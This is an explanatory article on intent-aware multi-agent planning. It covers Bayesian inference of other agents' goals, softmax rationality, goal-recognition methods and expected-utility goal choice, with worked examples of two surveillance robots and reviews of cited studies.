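# Intent-aware multi-agent planning: choosing goals in light of what other agents intend and believe

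## The planning problem and the ideas it rests on

Intent-aware planning is a family of methods for an agent, such as a robot or a program, that has to decide what to do while other agents are deciding too. The agent watches the others, estimates what each is trying to achieve, and picks its own goal with those estimates in mind. *Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qi and Zhu, 2018) gives the example of two drivers on a three-lane road who have both drifted slightly over a lane line, so each suspects the other is about to change lanes. The aggressive driver values the lane change enough to make it anyway, while the milder one goes straight.

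The planner is the agent whose decision is being considered, and the rest are the other agents. A goal is something an agent pursues over many steps, such as reaching a building, and the goal space is the set of goals among which the agents choose. An agent's intention, or intent, is the goal it is currently pursuing. The planner can see other agents' behaviour but not their intentions, and behaviour is often ambiguous. For example, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman on a street who pauses, turns round and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just posted a letter and be heading to her next errand, or she may be erratic.

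### Two robots, two buildings

Suppose two robots patrol a small town, and each must watch either building A or building B. Watching A alone is worth 1.0 to the planner, and watching B alone is worth 0.8. If both robots watch the same building, the second camera adds little and the planner's value drops by 0.6. The robots do not communicate. The planner's payoffs are then:

| | Other robot watches A | Other robot watches B |
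|---|---|---|
| Planner watches A | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Planner watches B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A planner that ignores the other robot compares 1.0 with 0.8 and always goes to A. If the other robot has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, both go to A, receive 0.4 each, and leave B unwatched. Either could have doubled its payoff by going to B instead. So the planner needs to know where the other robot is going, but it cannot observe this.

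The example simplifies a task from Qi and Zhu's experiments, in which three simulated flying robots try to see people entering buildings. The crowding problem also occurred in those experiments, when one baseline, a neural network with no explicit estimate of the other robots' goals, sent all three robots to the same building.

### The vocabulary of decisions

The standard terms come from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines most of them.

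A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robots are and where people are walking. An action is a single move, such as flying forward. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. After every action the agent receives a numerical reward, and its return is the sum of the rewards from that point on.

In a task that never ends, this sum can be infinite for good and mediocre policies alike, so it can't rank them. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The lower γ is, the less weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops after any given step, for instance a 5 percent risk that the robot's battery fails.

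A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent in an MDP sees the whole state, but the planner in the two-robot example cannot see the other robot's intention, which is part of the state.

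The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers such cases. The agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the true state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates the model with the tiger game, a standard example. One of two doors hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent can open a door or listen for a growl. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the agent hears the growl from the wrong side 15 percent of the time.

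A belief is a probability distribution over whatever the agent cannot see. The agent revises it using Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the new observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the tiger game, an agent that starts at 50–50 and hears a growl on the left raises its probability that the tiger is behind the left door to 85 percent. A second growl on the left raises it to about 97 percent. In a POMDP, the belief holds everything from past observations that matters for the decision, so the agent can forget the growls and keep only the number. For the two robots, the relevant number is p, the planner's probability that the other robot intends to watch A.

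Expected utility is the average value of an option over the possibilities, weighted by the agent's belief in each. After one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again, which has a reward of −1. After two growls on the left, the expected utility of opening the door is about 6.7, so the agent should open it. In the two-robot example, the expected utility is 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p) for watching A and 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) for watching B. At p = 0.5 these are 0.7 and 0.5, so the planner goes to A. At p = 0.9 they are 0.46 and 0.74, so it goes to B. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so a planner that is 60 percent confident the other robot is going to A should still go to A itself.

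A best response is a choice with the highest expected utility given a prediction of what the others will do. If a robot is certain to watch one of buildings A and B, the planner's best response is the other. When p is exactly 2/3, both buildings are best responses.

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. If both robots have the payoffs in the table, there are three such equilibria. In the first, the planner watches A and the other robot watches B. In the second, they swap. In the third, each robot picks at random, choosing A with probability 2/3. Each robot then gets 0.6 on average, less than the 0.8 that the robot at B gets when they split up, and they choose the same building five times out of nine.

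Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two reasons why a planner cannot in general compute an equilibrium and play its part in it instead of guessing at other agents' intentions. There may be several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, as with the robots, and an equilibrium does not specify how to respond to an agent that is not playing its part. Responding to a belief avoids both problems, since any belief yields a best response. But the response is only as good as the belief and the model of the other agent behind it.

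### Why plan over goals

These definitions don't specify what the planner chooses between. It could choose single actions, as much of reinforcement learning does. In Qi and Zhu's simulation, the actions are forward, backward, left and right. If a building is ten moves away, one robot has 4^10 possible sequences of moves, just over a million, and two robots moving at once have about a trillion combinations. If the planner chooses goals instead, the two-robot example has four combinations.

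Feedback is also much less sparse at the level of goals. In the surveillance task, a reward arrives only when somebody enters a building, so nearly every move earns nothing, and a learner that works move by move has to figure out which of many earlier moves led to the reward. Connecting the reward to the decision to watch that building is far easier.

The goal-level planner chooses which building to fly to, and an existing path planner works out how to get there, which such planners do well. Qi and Zhu stress that this makes the system modular, because an engineer can swap in a better path planner or a better method of predicting intentions without changing the rest. They contrast this with treating the whole problem as a POMDP over actions. Most algorithms for solving POMDPs require a model of how the world responds to each action, which an agent rarely has when the world contains other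 agents. Even with such a model, finding an exact solution is generally computationally intractable.

Reasoning over a list of goals simplifies planning, but the planner can then only attribute listed goals to the other robot. It may mistake a robot heading to an unlisted charging station for one heading to A. It can also miss conflicts on the way to the goals, such as when two robots with different destinations cross paths in a narrow street. The path planner has to handle those conflicts.

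### Where the approach comes from

The oldest of these ideas comes from economics. Two firms competing on price may not know each other's costs. The price one firm should charge then depends on what it believes about the other's costs, what it believes the other believes about its costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by letting each player be one of several possible "types", where a type covers both what the player wants and what it believes. Each player knows its own type, assigns probabilities to the types of the others, and maximises its expected payoff. For most of the work he assumed that these probabilities all derive from one distribution known to every player, which is a strong assumption for two robots that have never met. In later planning research, "type" has come to mean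 a complete hypothesis about how another agent behaves in every situation.

The distinction between intentions and wishes owes much to work on belief-desire-intention agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes programs with three components: beliefs hold information about the environment, desires hold objectives and their priorities, and intentions hold the currently chosen course of action. Rao and Georgeff justify the third component with an example from air-traffic management, where the wind can shift while the system is still working out a landing sequence. A system that reconsiders everything at every step is too slow, while one that never reconsiders will carry on with plans that no longer work. An intention avoids both problems because the system commits to it but can still reconsider it. Intentions are also worth inferring because they persist. An observer could predict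 almost nothing about a robot that picked a new goal every second.

Research on inferring other agents' goals from their actions began as a field called plan recognition. Kautz and Allen (1986) used logic to find which goals the observed actions could serve, and Charniak and Goldman (1991) added probabilities. The probabilities linking actions to goals had to be available in advance. Baker and colleagues instead derived them from a model of planning. They assumed that the agent is roughly rational, computed what it would do to pursue each goal, and used Bayes' rule to infer its goal from what it did. They called this inverse planning and tested it against people's judgments about dots moving through mazes.

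An ordinary POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in the environment, so the planner learns nothing about any particular agent. The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first published in 2005, adds models of the other agents, including their beliefs, to the hidden state. In 2018, Qi and Zhu described "intent-aware" planning in the goal space, where the planner's belief about each agent's goal directly affects the value it assigns to its own goals.

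### The planning loop

An agent that plans this way repeats a loop in which it observes, infers other agents' intentions, values each goal, chooses one, and acts. With the two robots, one pass might go as follows.

The planner starts with no information about where the other robot is heading, so p = 0.5. Watching A is worth 0.7 and watching B 0.5, so the planner sends its own robot towards A. The other robot then turns towards A. Suppose a robot heading for A would make that turn 80 percent of the time and one heading for B 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule raises p from 0.5 to 0.8. Watching A is now worth 0.52 and watching B 0.68, so the planner changes its goal to B and the path planner computes a new route.

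The other robot may be running the same loop. If it saw the planner set off for A, it may have switched to B at the same moment, so both robots are now flying to B and both have reason to turn back. Qi and Zhu describe the same problem with two agents at opposite ends of a bridge, who both go, then both yield, then both go again. In their solution, each agent sometimes sticks with its previous choice at random, so that eventually one holds its course while the other gives way. The planner can tell that this has happened only by observing the other robot again.

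## Listing possible goals and inferring which one each agent pursues

The planning loop represents all the planner's information about the other robot's intention as one number, p. To compute such a number, the planner needs a list of goals the other agent might have and a rule for revising the probability of each goal as it observes the agent's movements.

### How fine the goals should be

The same robot's goal could be listed as watching the north side of town, building A, or building A's back door, depending on how finely the list divides goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated town with two levels of goals. Pedestrians choose one of six categories of activity, then one of the four places in that category.

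A fine-grained goal predicts more of what the agent will do, but it takes longer to identify because the routes to neighbouring goals overlap until late. On one map used in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), the routes to two of the goals separate only at the last fork. Longer lists of goals also require more computation. Many methods compute a new plan for every goal after every observation, so ten goals and a hundred observations need about a thousand plans. Tesch and colleagues' method avoids this replanning by computing likely paths to each goal in advance.

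Two goals are worth listing separately if the difference between them could change the planner's choice. The two robots' payoffs depend on which building the partner watches, not which door, so the list can leave out the doors. Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* that inferring the wrong goals does no harm if the planner would have acted the same way knowing the right ones.

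Splitting a goal can also shift the starting probabilities by accident. A planner that lists buildings A and B as equally likely goals gives B a probability of 1/2. If it instead lists A, B's front door and B's back door as equally likely, B's probability rises to 2/3 without any new evidence. The planner should assign probabilities to the buildings first and then divide B's probability between its doors.

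### Agents with several goals

An agent may pursue more than one goal at a time. Dann and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to make a stick and a plank. Both need wood, so it collects wood for both before making either. If the planner assigns a probability to each single goal, the probabilities have to add up to 1, so any evidence for the stick wrongly counts against the plank. The planner could instead list every set of goals, but ten goals form 1,024 sets, and in the method that Dann and colleagues build on, each set would need its own trained model.

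They solve this by scoring each goal separately. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent pursuing only that goal would take the observed action, averaged over time with more weight on recent actions. The planner keeps every goal whose score is within 2.5 of the best, which roughly means that a typical recent action is at most 12 times less likely under that goal than under the best-scoring one. The rule can miss goals the agent has but is not yet working on. Dann and colleagues accept this because the planner mostly needs to predict the next few actions.

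Dann and colleagues tested the method in Craft World, a simulated game of gathering materials and making things, using ten scenarios and four kinds of partner. Each item made was worth one point. Their planner, which was given a list of the partner's possible goals, scored on average 0.79 points more than a planner that ignored the partner and 0.20 less than one that was given the partner's actual goals. It beat the planner with the actual goals in 8 of the 40 combinations of scenario and partner. Dann and colleagues suggest that the informed planner had a worse model of how some partners pursued their goals. It modelled them as working on all their goals jointly, while the new planner modelled them as taking one goal at a time.

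### Fixed and open lists

Most research on goal recognition assumes a finite list that contains the true goal. *GRAIL* (2026), which trains a separate model for each goal, still makes this assumption. A planner with an incomplete list can become confident in a wrong goal, as with the unlisted charging station.

Some methods make the list of possible goals easy to change. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) trains a network to produce realistic paths to any given coordinates. Because the network takes the goal as input instead of predicting it from a path, an engineer can add a new destination without retraining it, but someone still has to supply the destinations.

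Open-ended methods generate the list of possible goals as they go. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how people do this by showing 100 participants animations of someone stacking lettered blocks and asking them to guess the word. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. In their model, the observer holds only a few guesses at a time. After each move, it adds words that would complete the letters stacked so far, works out how well each guess explains all the moves, and discards the poor ones. For example, when "i" goes on top of "n" and "k", the model adds "pink". If "t" then goes on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its probability, because someone spelling it would not cover the letter they need next.

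When the model held only two guesses at a time, its answers overlapped with people's by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that evaluated every possible word scored 0.31, and people's overlap with each other was 0.44. These differences are modest, and overlap with people doesn't measure accuracy. When early moves pointed to the wrong word, both people and the two-guess model tended to stick with it. Holding ten guesses instead of two raised the average probability the model gave the true word from 0.15 to 0.18.

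A language model can propose goals when there is no dictionary of goals to choose from. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses the task and helps. A language model proposes tasks, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene. It keeps proposing until the estimated chance of a new idea falls to 5 percent, and the number of times it proposed each task determines that task's starting probability. If the person's movements point away from every listed task, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. Of the 12 people who tried the system, 11 preferred it to the alternatives. Participants finished about as fast and as often as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering.

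Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added speech to the evidence used to infer goals. In their method, BALI, a person and a robot take turns preparing a meal. The person states loose preferences, such as something sweet for breakfast. After each of the person's moves, a language model lists dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and drops those that no longer fit. The robot looks a few moves ahead and picks an action that suits the likely dishes. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting the person.

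The main test consisted of 967 simulated sessions, in each of which a simulated person followed one of 30 recipes of 9 to 31 steps. Ghose and colleagues compared BALI with a language model that picks actions from the stated preferences, a method that looks only at actions, and GOOD, an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone. The table shows the results when the robot did not have the list of recipes. The first two columns show how far through the session each event occurred.

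| Method | First correct guess | Last wrong guess | Steps with the right top guess | Unneeded steps by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only, small | 41% | 60% | 56.4% | 13.1 |
| Language model only, large | 35% | 70% | 45.4% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 23% | 77% | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 24% | 60% | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 20% | 60% | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | within 10% | 6–7% | 75.2% | 4.1 |
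| BALI with questions, large model | within 10% | 6–7% | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Combining speech and actions made the robot far more useful, with about a third as many unneeded steps as GOOD. But without questions, BALI's top guess was barely more accurate than GOOD's, and wrong guesses persisted just as long. Accuracy improved greatly only when the robot asked questions, about two per session. The figures with questions are not quite consistent, though, because if the top guess is wrong on more than a fifth of the steps, the last wrong guess can't come, on average, 7 percent of the way through.

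In a second test, the robot had the list of 30 recipes, which cut the unneeded steps from 4.9 to 1.9 without questions. Adding 10,000 example sequences for each recipe cut them to 0.1, so knowing how people go about each goal also helped a lot. With questions added, the unneeded steps disappeared and the top guess was right 95 percent of the time. Unlike real cooks, the simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a physical robot, which took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step.

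### Learning from single actions

Once it has a list, the planner uses Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability of each goal before the planner sees the agent act. The likelihood is the probability that the agent would act as it did if it had that goal. The posterior is the updated belief:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling.

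The likelihood comes from inverse planning, with the assumption that the agent usually, but not always, picks an action that is valuable for its goal. The usual formula is the softmax, also called the Boltzmann distribution:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. Some papers, including *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) and the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, put a minus sign in front of β because they use the cost of an action instead of its value.

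Suppose the partner in the two-robot example can step towards A or B. A step towards a building is worth 2 to a robot heading there and 1 to a robot heading for the other building. With β = 1, a robot heading for A steps towards A with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and towards B with probability 0.27. The probabilities are reversed for a robot heading for B.

The planner starts at 50–50 and sees one step towards A. The posterior for A is 0.5 × 0.73 divided by (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27), which is 0.73. After a second step towards A it is 0.88. Different values of β give different beliefs from the same steps:

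| β | Belief in A after one step towards A | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

In this example, each step towards A multiplies the odds of A against B by e^β, and each step towards B divides them by e^β. Two steps towards the same goal at β = 1 therefore change the odds as much as one step at β = 2, and one step towards each goal leaves the odds unchanged.

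The choice of β can decide where the planner goes. With the payoffs in the earlier example, the planner should switch to B once it assigns a probability above 2/3 to the partner going to A. It switches after one step at β = 1 and after two steps at β = 0.5. If β is too high, a single stray step by the partner can send the planner to the wrong building, and if it is too low, the planner reacts late.

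No single β is right for every problem, partly because the right β depends on the units of value. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried β from 0.25 to 4 and found that β = 1 best matched people's guesses about the blocks, but that number doesn't apply to flying robots.

The formula also assumes that each departure from the best action is independent of the others. If a partner heading for A goes around a crane, it may take five steps towards B for one reason, but the planner will count them as five separate pieces of evidence. A better model of the route would remove this error, and capping the belief can reduce its effect. Fu and colleagues cap the belief in any one goal at 0.95. In the two-robot example at β = 1, this cap reduces the number of steps towards B needed to cancel ten steps towards A from ten to three.

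The prior matters most when there is little evidence. If the planner initially gives A a probability of 20 percent, one step towards A at β = 1 raises it to only 40 percent. Qi and Zhu use either equal probabilities or the planner's own valuation of each goal. Using its own valuation makes sense if the agents want similar things, but misleads the planner if they don't.

A poor prior can affect a planner's payoffs long after the evidence has corrected it. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) had a planner play 78 simple two-player games repeatedly, with ten candidate types for the opponent and ten ways of setting the prior. The candidates always included the true type. The planner often identified it within three to five rounds, yet its payoffs could still depend on the prior much later. Different priors led to different opening moves,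 and the opponent adapted to those moves.

### Scoring whole paths

Computing the value of every action for every goal can be expensive when the agent moves through continuous space. Qi and Zhu instead compare the partner's whole path so far with the path it would have taken towards each goal:

P(observed path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × distance between the observed and predicted paths)

Suppose the observed path is a distance of 1 from the predicted path to goal A and 3 from the predicted path to goal B. With an even prior and β = 1, the planner assigns A a probability of 0.88.

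The distance should not depend on timing. If the partner hovers for three seconds and then continues to A, it stays behind schedule, and comparing the two paths second by second would make it look as if it had strayed. Qi and Zhu use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the paths in time to find the closest match. It can match all three seconds of hovering to one point on the predicted path, so the delay adds little to the distance. Tesch and colleagues illustrate this with a path of three points and one of four, where the last point of the short path matches the last two of the long one. The distance is the sum over all matched pairs, so a camera that records positions twice as often roughly doubles every distance, which has the same effect as doubling β.

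Predicting only one path per goal can also mislead the planner. If two streets to A are equally good and the path planner predicts one of them, a partner that takes the other seems to be going somewhere else. Tesch and colleagues store several good paths for each goal and score the goal by its best match rather than its average match, because a close match with one route to A is good evidence for A no matter how badly the other routes fit.

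Paths to different goals often begin the same way. If the streets to A and B share their first hundred metres, a partner is equally likely to fly along that stretch under either goal, so the planner's belief should stay at 0.5. Anschel and Keren point out that many methods settle on one goal too early. For instance, a classifier trained to predict the correct goal learns to put nearly all its probability on one goal even when the evidence fits several.

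Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps. For each candidate goal, the model generates a path that leads there and fits the observations so far, and the method then compares the results using Bayes' rule. In tests on simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts, the probability it assigned stayed spread across the plausible goals for longer than it did with filters and classifiers. This matters for planning because the best choice depends on how probable goal A is, not just on whether it is the most likely goal.

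### When the beliefs come out right

A type consists of a goal, a value of β and a planning method. Albrecht and colleagues asked when a planner's beliefs about types become correct as observations accumulate.

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the probabilities that a type gives to each observed action. Albrecht and colleagues call the result the product posterior. They prove that the planner's predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth if the other agent's type never changes and is on the list, and the planner gave every type on the list a prior above zero. The proof extends a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer on repeated games.

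The theorem guarantees correct predictions, but the planner may never find out which type it faces. In Albrecht and colleagues' example, the other agent cooperates as long as the planner does. Each time the planner defects, the agent may start defecting forever, with a probability of 10 percent for one type and 50 percent for the other. If this happens the first time the planner defects, a planner with an even prior gives the 50 percent type a probability of 5/6. From then on both types behave identically, so the belief stays at 5/6 however long the game lasts. The planner no longer needs to identify the type, since it predicts every future action correctly.

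Ordinary updating can fail if the agent switches between types. Suppose one type always chooses action A, another always chooses B, and the agent draws one of them at random each round. Once the agent has taken both actions, neither type alone could have produced the full history, so both likelihoods are zero and the posterior is undefined.

The softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, but the planner then becomes confident for no good reason. Suppose the partner in the two-robot example picks a new goal at random before every step. After 100 steps, it would be quite ordinary for 55 to have gone towards A and 45 towards B. At β = 1 this multiplies the odds by e^10, so the planner gives A a probability above 99.99 percent, even though the next step is equally likely to go towards either goal. People who occasionally change goals cause a milder version of this problem, which the section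 on detecting misreadings discusses.

Albrecht and colleagues also study the sum posterior, which adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. For the agent that alternates at random between always-A and always-B, both types' totals grow at the same rate, so the belief correctly settles at one half for each.

But adding can give wrong answers even when the agent never changes. Suppose the agent always chooses A, and the planner considers two types: one that always chooses A, and one that chooses A or B with equal probability. After 100 rounds the first type has a total of 100 and the second a total of 50, so the sum posterior is 2/3 and 1/3, and more rounds won't change it. With the product posterior, the second type is already 1,024 times less likely than the first after ten rounds.

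The sum posterior is certain to reach the right answer if, in the long run, the types almost never assign positive probability to the same observed action and each type acts almost deterministically. Softmax types violate both conditions. In the two-robot example at β = 1, suppose the partner wants A throughout and steps towards it 73 percent of the time, exactly as in the model. The sum posterior for A then settles at 0.61, below the 2/3 at which the planner should switch to B, so the planner keeps flying to the building that the partner is already watching. The product posterior would approach 1.

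Albrecht and colleagues recommend choosing types that rarely act alike, since near-identical types waste computation. This is often impossible when the types are goals, because robots bound for different buildings may share a street for most of the way. So the product posterior is usually the better choice if the partner is likely to keep its goal.

When there are several other agents, their types may also depend on each other. Suppose two partners switch goals but never watch the same building. A sum posterior that treats them separately eventually gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur. Albrecht and colleagues fix this by scoring combinations of types directly, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. Inferring how a team has divided its tasks, which a later section covers, also requires reasoning about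 combinations.

### Agents that are mistaken or only partly informed

So far the planner has valued the partner's actions using the true state of the world, but the partner acts on what it believes. If the partner wrongly thinks that the direct street to A is closed, it may take a detour towards B, and a planner that ignores this false belief will conclude that the partner wants B.

The remedy is to infer the goal and the belief together. Ying and colleagues calculate the value of each action from the state the agent believes it is in:

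P(action | goal, agent's belief) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal, given that belief)

The planner then applies Bayes' rule to pairs, each consisting of a goal and a belief. To continue the example, suppose the planner gives A and B equal probability and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the partner believes the direct street to A is closed. The detour starts towards B, so a partner that wants A but believes the street closed steps towards B with probability 0.73, as does one that wants B. With β = 1, the calculation after one step towards B is:

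| Partner's goal and belief | Prior | Probability of a step towards B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, thinks the street is open | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Wants A, thinks the street is closed | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Wants B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The probability that the partner wants A is now 0.33, compared with 0.27 if the planner had ignored false beliefs. The gap widens with more steps, to 0.24 against 0.12 after two. The probability of A never falls below 1/6 while the partner stays on the shared route, because a partner taking the detour to A would make the same steps as one who wants B. The planner can distinguish the two explanations only if the route forks or it has evidence about what the partner has seen.

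The partner's belief can change as it moves, so inferring its goal depends on what it has seen. *AutoToM* (2025) and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) both treat the observed agent as solving its own POMDP. At each step, the planner works out what the agent could have observed, how that would have changed its belief, and how likely its next action would then be under each goal. For example, if the partner flies past the street and sees that it is open, a later turn towards B is much stronger evidence that it wants B.

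When the other agent is well informed, the planner can also use this inference to learn about the world. In an online treasure hunt run by Ying and colleagues, 222 people each played alongside a computer-controlled agent. Players sometimes needed an amulet held by one of several wizards. The other agent knew which wizard had it, so a player could either pay to watch where that agent went or search alone. On one map, players watched for an average of 2.9 steps. On a version with two more wizards, where the agent's route stayed ambiguous for longer, they watched for 7.0. How long people watched correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that inferred the agent's goal and weighed the cost of watching against that of searching. Since the other agent was always well informed, the experiment provides little evidence about how well people detect false beliefs.

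Doering and colleagues test false beliefs directly in a simulated town. Every place in the town is open, but each pedestrian may believe that some are closed, and will then usually go to another place of the same kind. Each of the 24 places may seem open or closed, which gives nearly 17 million combinations of beliefs, too many to consider one by one. Doering and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier trips, and to estimate which places the pedestrian thinks are closed by comparing those trips with five recent ones. For example, a pedestrian who often visited a café but has lately stopped probably thinks it is closed.

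The network predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path, so a planner can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict a visit there, though the effect was not straightforward. Training required the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which the simulator supplied but data on real people do not include.

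## Choosing a goal by expected utility

Once the planner has a probability for each goal the partner might have, it can calculate the expected utility of each of its own goals. In the two-robot example, this takes a table of four payoffs. With ten agents and five goals each, the table would have 5^10 entries, almost ten million, and the planner would also need the probability of every combination of the others' goals. Qi and Zhu replace the table with a sum.

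### Utility as a sum of influences

In their method, the utility of a goal is its own value plus a contribution from every other agent:

u(g) = v(g) + Σ w(g; j, l) × p(j, l)

Here v(g) is what goal g by itself is worth to the planner, and p(j, l) is the probability that agent j intends goal l. The influence weight w(g; j, l) is how much the value of g changes if j intends l. The sum covers every other agent and every goal that agent might have, and the planner picks the goal with the highest total. For ten agents and five goals, the planner needs 230 numbers instead of ten million. If the planner loses sight of an agent, it leaves out that agent's terms.

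For the two robots, v(A) is 1.0 and v(B) is 0.8. The weight is −0.6 if the partner wants the same building and 0 if it wants the other one. With p as the probability that the partner wants A, the utilities are:

u(A) = 1.0 − 0.6p

u(B) = 0.8 − 0.6(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

These values match the expected utilities from the payoff table, so the choice still flips at p = 2/3. After the partner takes one step towards A, with β = 1, the belief is p = 0.73. Watching A is then worth 0.56 and watching B is worth 0.64, so the planner goes to B.

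The formula is exact when there is only one partner, because expected utility is linear in p. It is an approximation when there are several other agents.

The weights can describe five relations between two agents' goals. The examples here are illustrations, apart from the two cameras:

| Influence weight | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, same goal | The agents help each other at one goal | Two robots lift a heavy crate |
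| Positive, different goals | Each goal makes the other more useful | One robot unlocks a door, and another carries the crate through |
| Negative, same goal | The agents compete for one goal | Two cameras watch one building |
| Negative, different goals | One goal spoils the other | One robot airs a room that another is heating |
| Close to zero | No effect | The robots work in separate towns |

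The weights don't have to be mutual. A robot may gain from watching the building a person is walking to, while the person doesn't care where the robot is.

Qi and Zhu say these relations make the method easy to interpret, and it is easier to interpret than a neural network, but a single weight can mislead. Suppose an engineer sets v(A) to 0.4 and gives the planner a bonus of 0.6 for watching A when the partner wants B. Then u(A) = 0.4 + 0.6(1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p, which is the same line as before. The planner behaves identically, although a positive weight for splitting up has replaced the negative weight for sharing a building. If the partner is always present, only the differences between the weights on its possible goals are meaningful. If it is sometimes absent, v(A) has to be the value of watching A alone, and this determines the other weights.

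### Sharing weights by type

Qi and Zhu attach weights to types of agent, such as robots and people, and types of goal, such as buildings and entrances to the town. A separate weight for each person and each building would be useless when the number of people changes, as it does from minute to minute, or in a new town with different buildings. With weights for types, what a robot learns from one person approaching one building applies to every person and every building.

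Besides type, each robot has to distinguish whether another robot is going to the same building as itself or a different one. The printed formula indexes the weights only by type, but the learned weights also depend on this distinction.

Sharing also has a drawback. If A and B are both just buildings, they have the same own value, so the planner can't represent that A is worth 1.0 and B 0.8. To give them different values, an engineer would have to define two types of building, such as busy and quiet, and know in advance which type each one is.

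Adding up the influences makes good sense for people. If five people each have a 40 percent chance of entering A, the probabilities sum to 2, which is the expected number of arrivals whether or not the people are walking together. Adding works less well for other robots. In the surveillance experiment, robots that see the same person enter split a reward of 1, so a second robot reduces the first robot's share by 1/2, but a third reduces it by only another 1/6. A single weight per robot has to subtract the same amount both times.

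### Learning the weights from rewards

A robot that starts without payoffs has to learn v and w from the rewards it receives. Qi and Zhu use a version of Sarsa, a standard algorithm named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. In their version, the actions are goals.

The surveillance task never ends, so Qi and Zhu judge a policy by its average reward, which gives more weight to long-run behaviour than discounting does. They write that discounting does not apply to such tasks, which is too strong, since it is commonly used for them. The robot keeps a running estimate of its average reward, r̄, and learns how much better or worse than average its rewards tend to be after it chooses each goal.

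Suppose the robot was pursuing goal g, received reward r, updated its beliefs and then chose goal g′. It first computes an error:

δ = r − r̄ + u(g′) − u(g)

Here u(g′) uses the new beliefs and u(g) the old ones. The error is positive if the reward was above average or the robot's prospects improved. The robot then adjusts everything that contributed to u(g):

r̄ ← r̄ + ηδ

v(g) ← v(g) + αδ

w(g; j, l) ← w(g; j, l) + αδ × p(j, l)

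The learning rates α and η are small positive numbers. (Qi and Zhu write β for η, but their β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) Each weight changes in proportion to the probability of the intention it belongs to, so the robot attributes a good or bad result mainly to the intentions it thought the others had.

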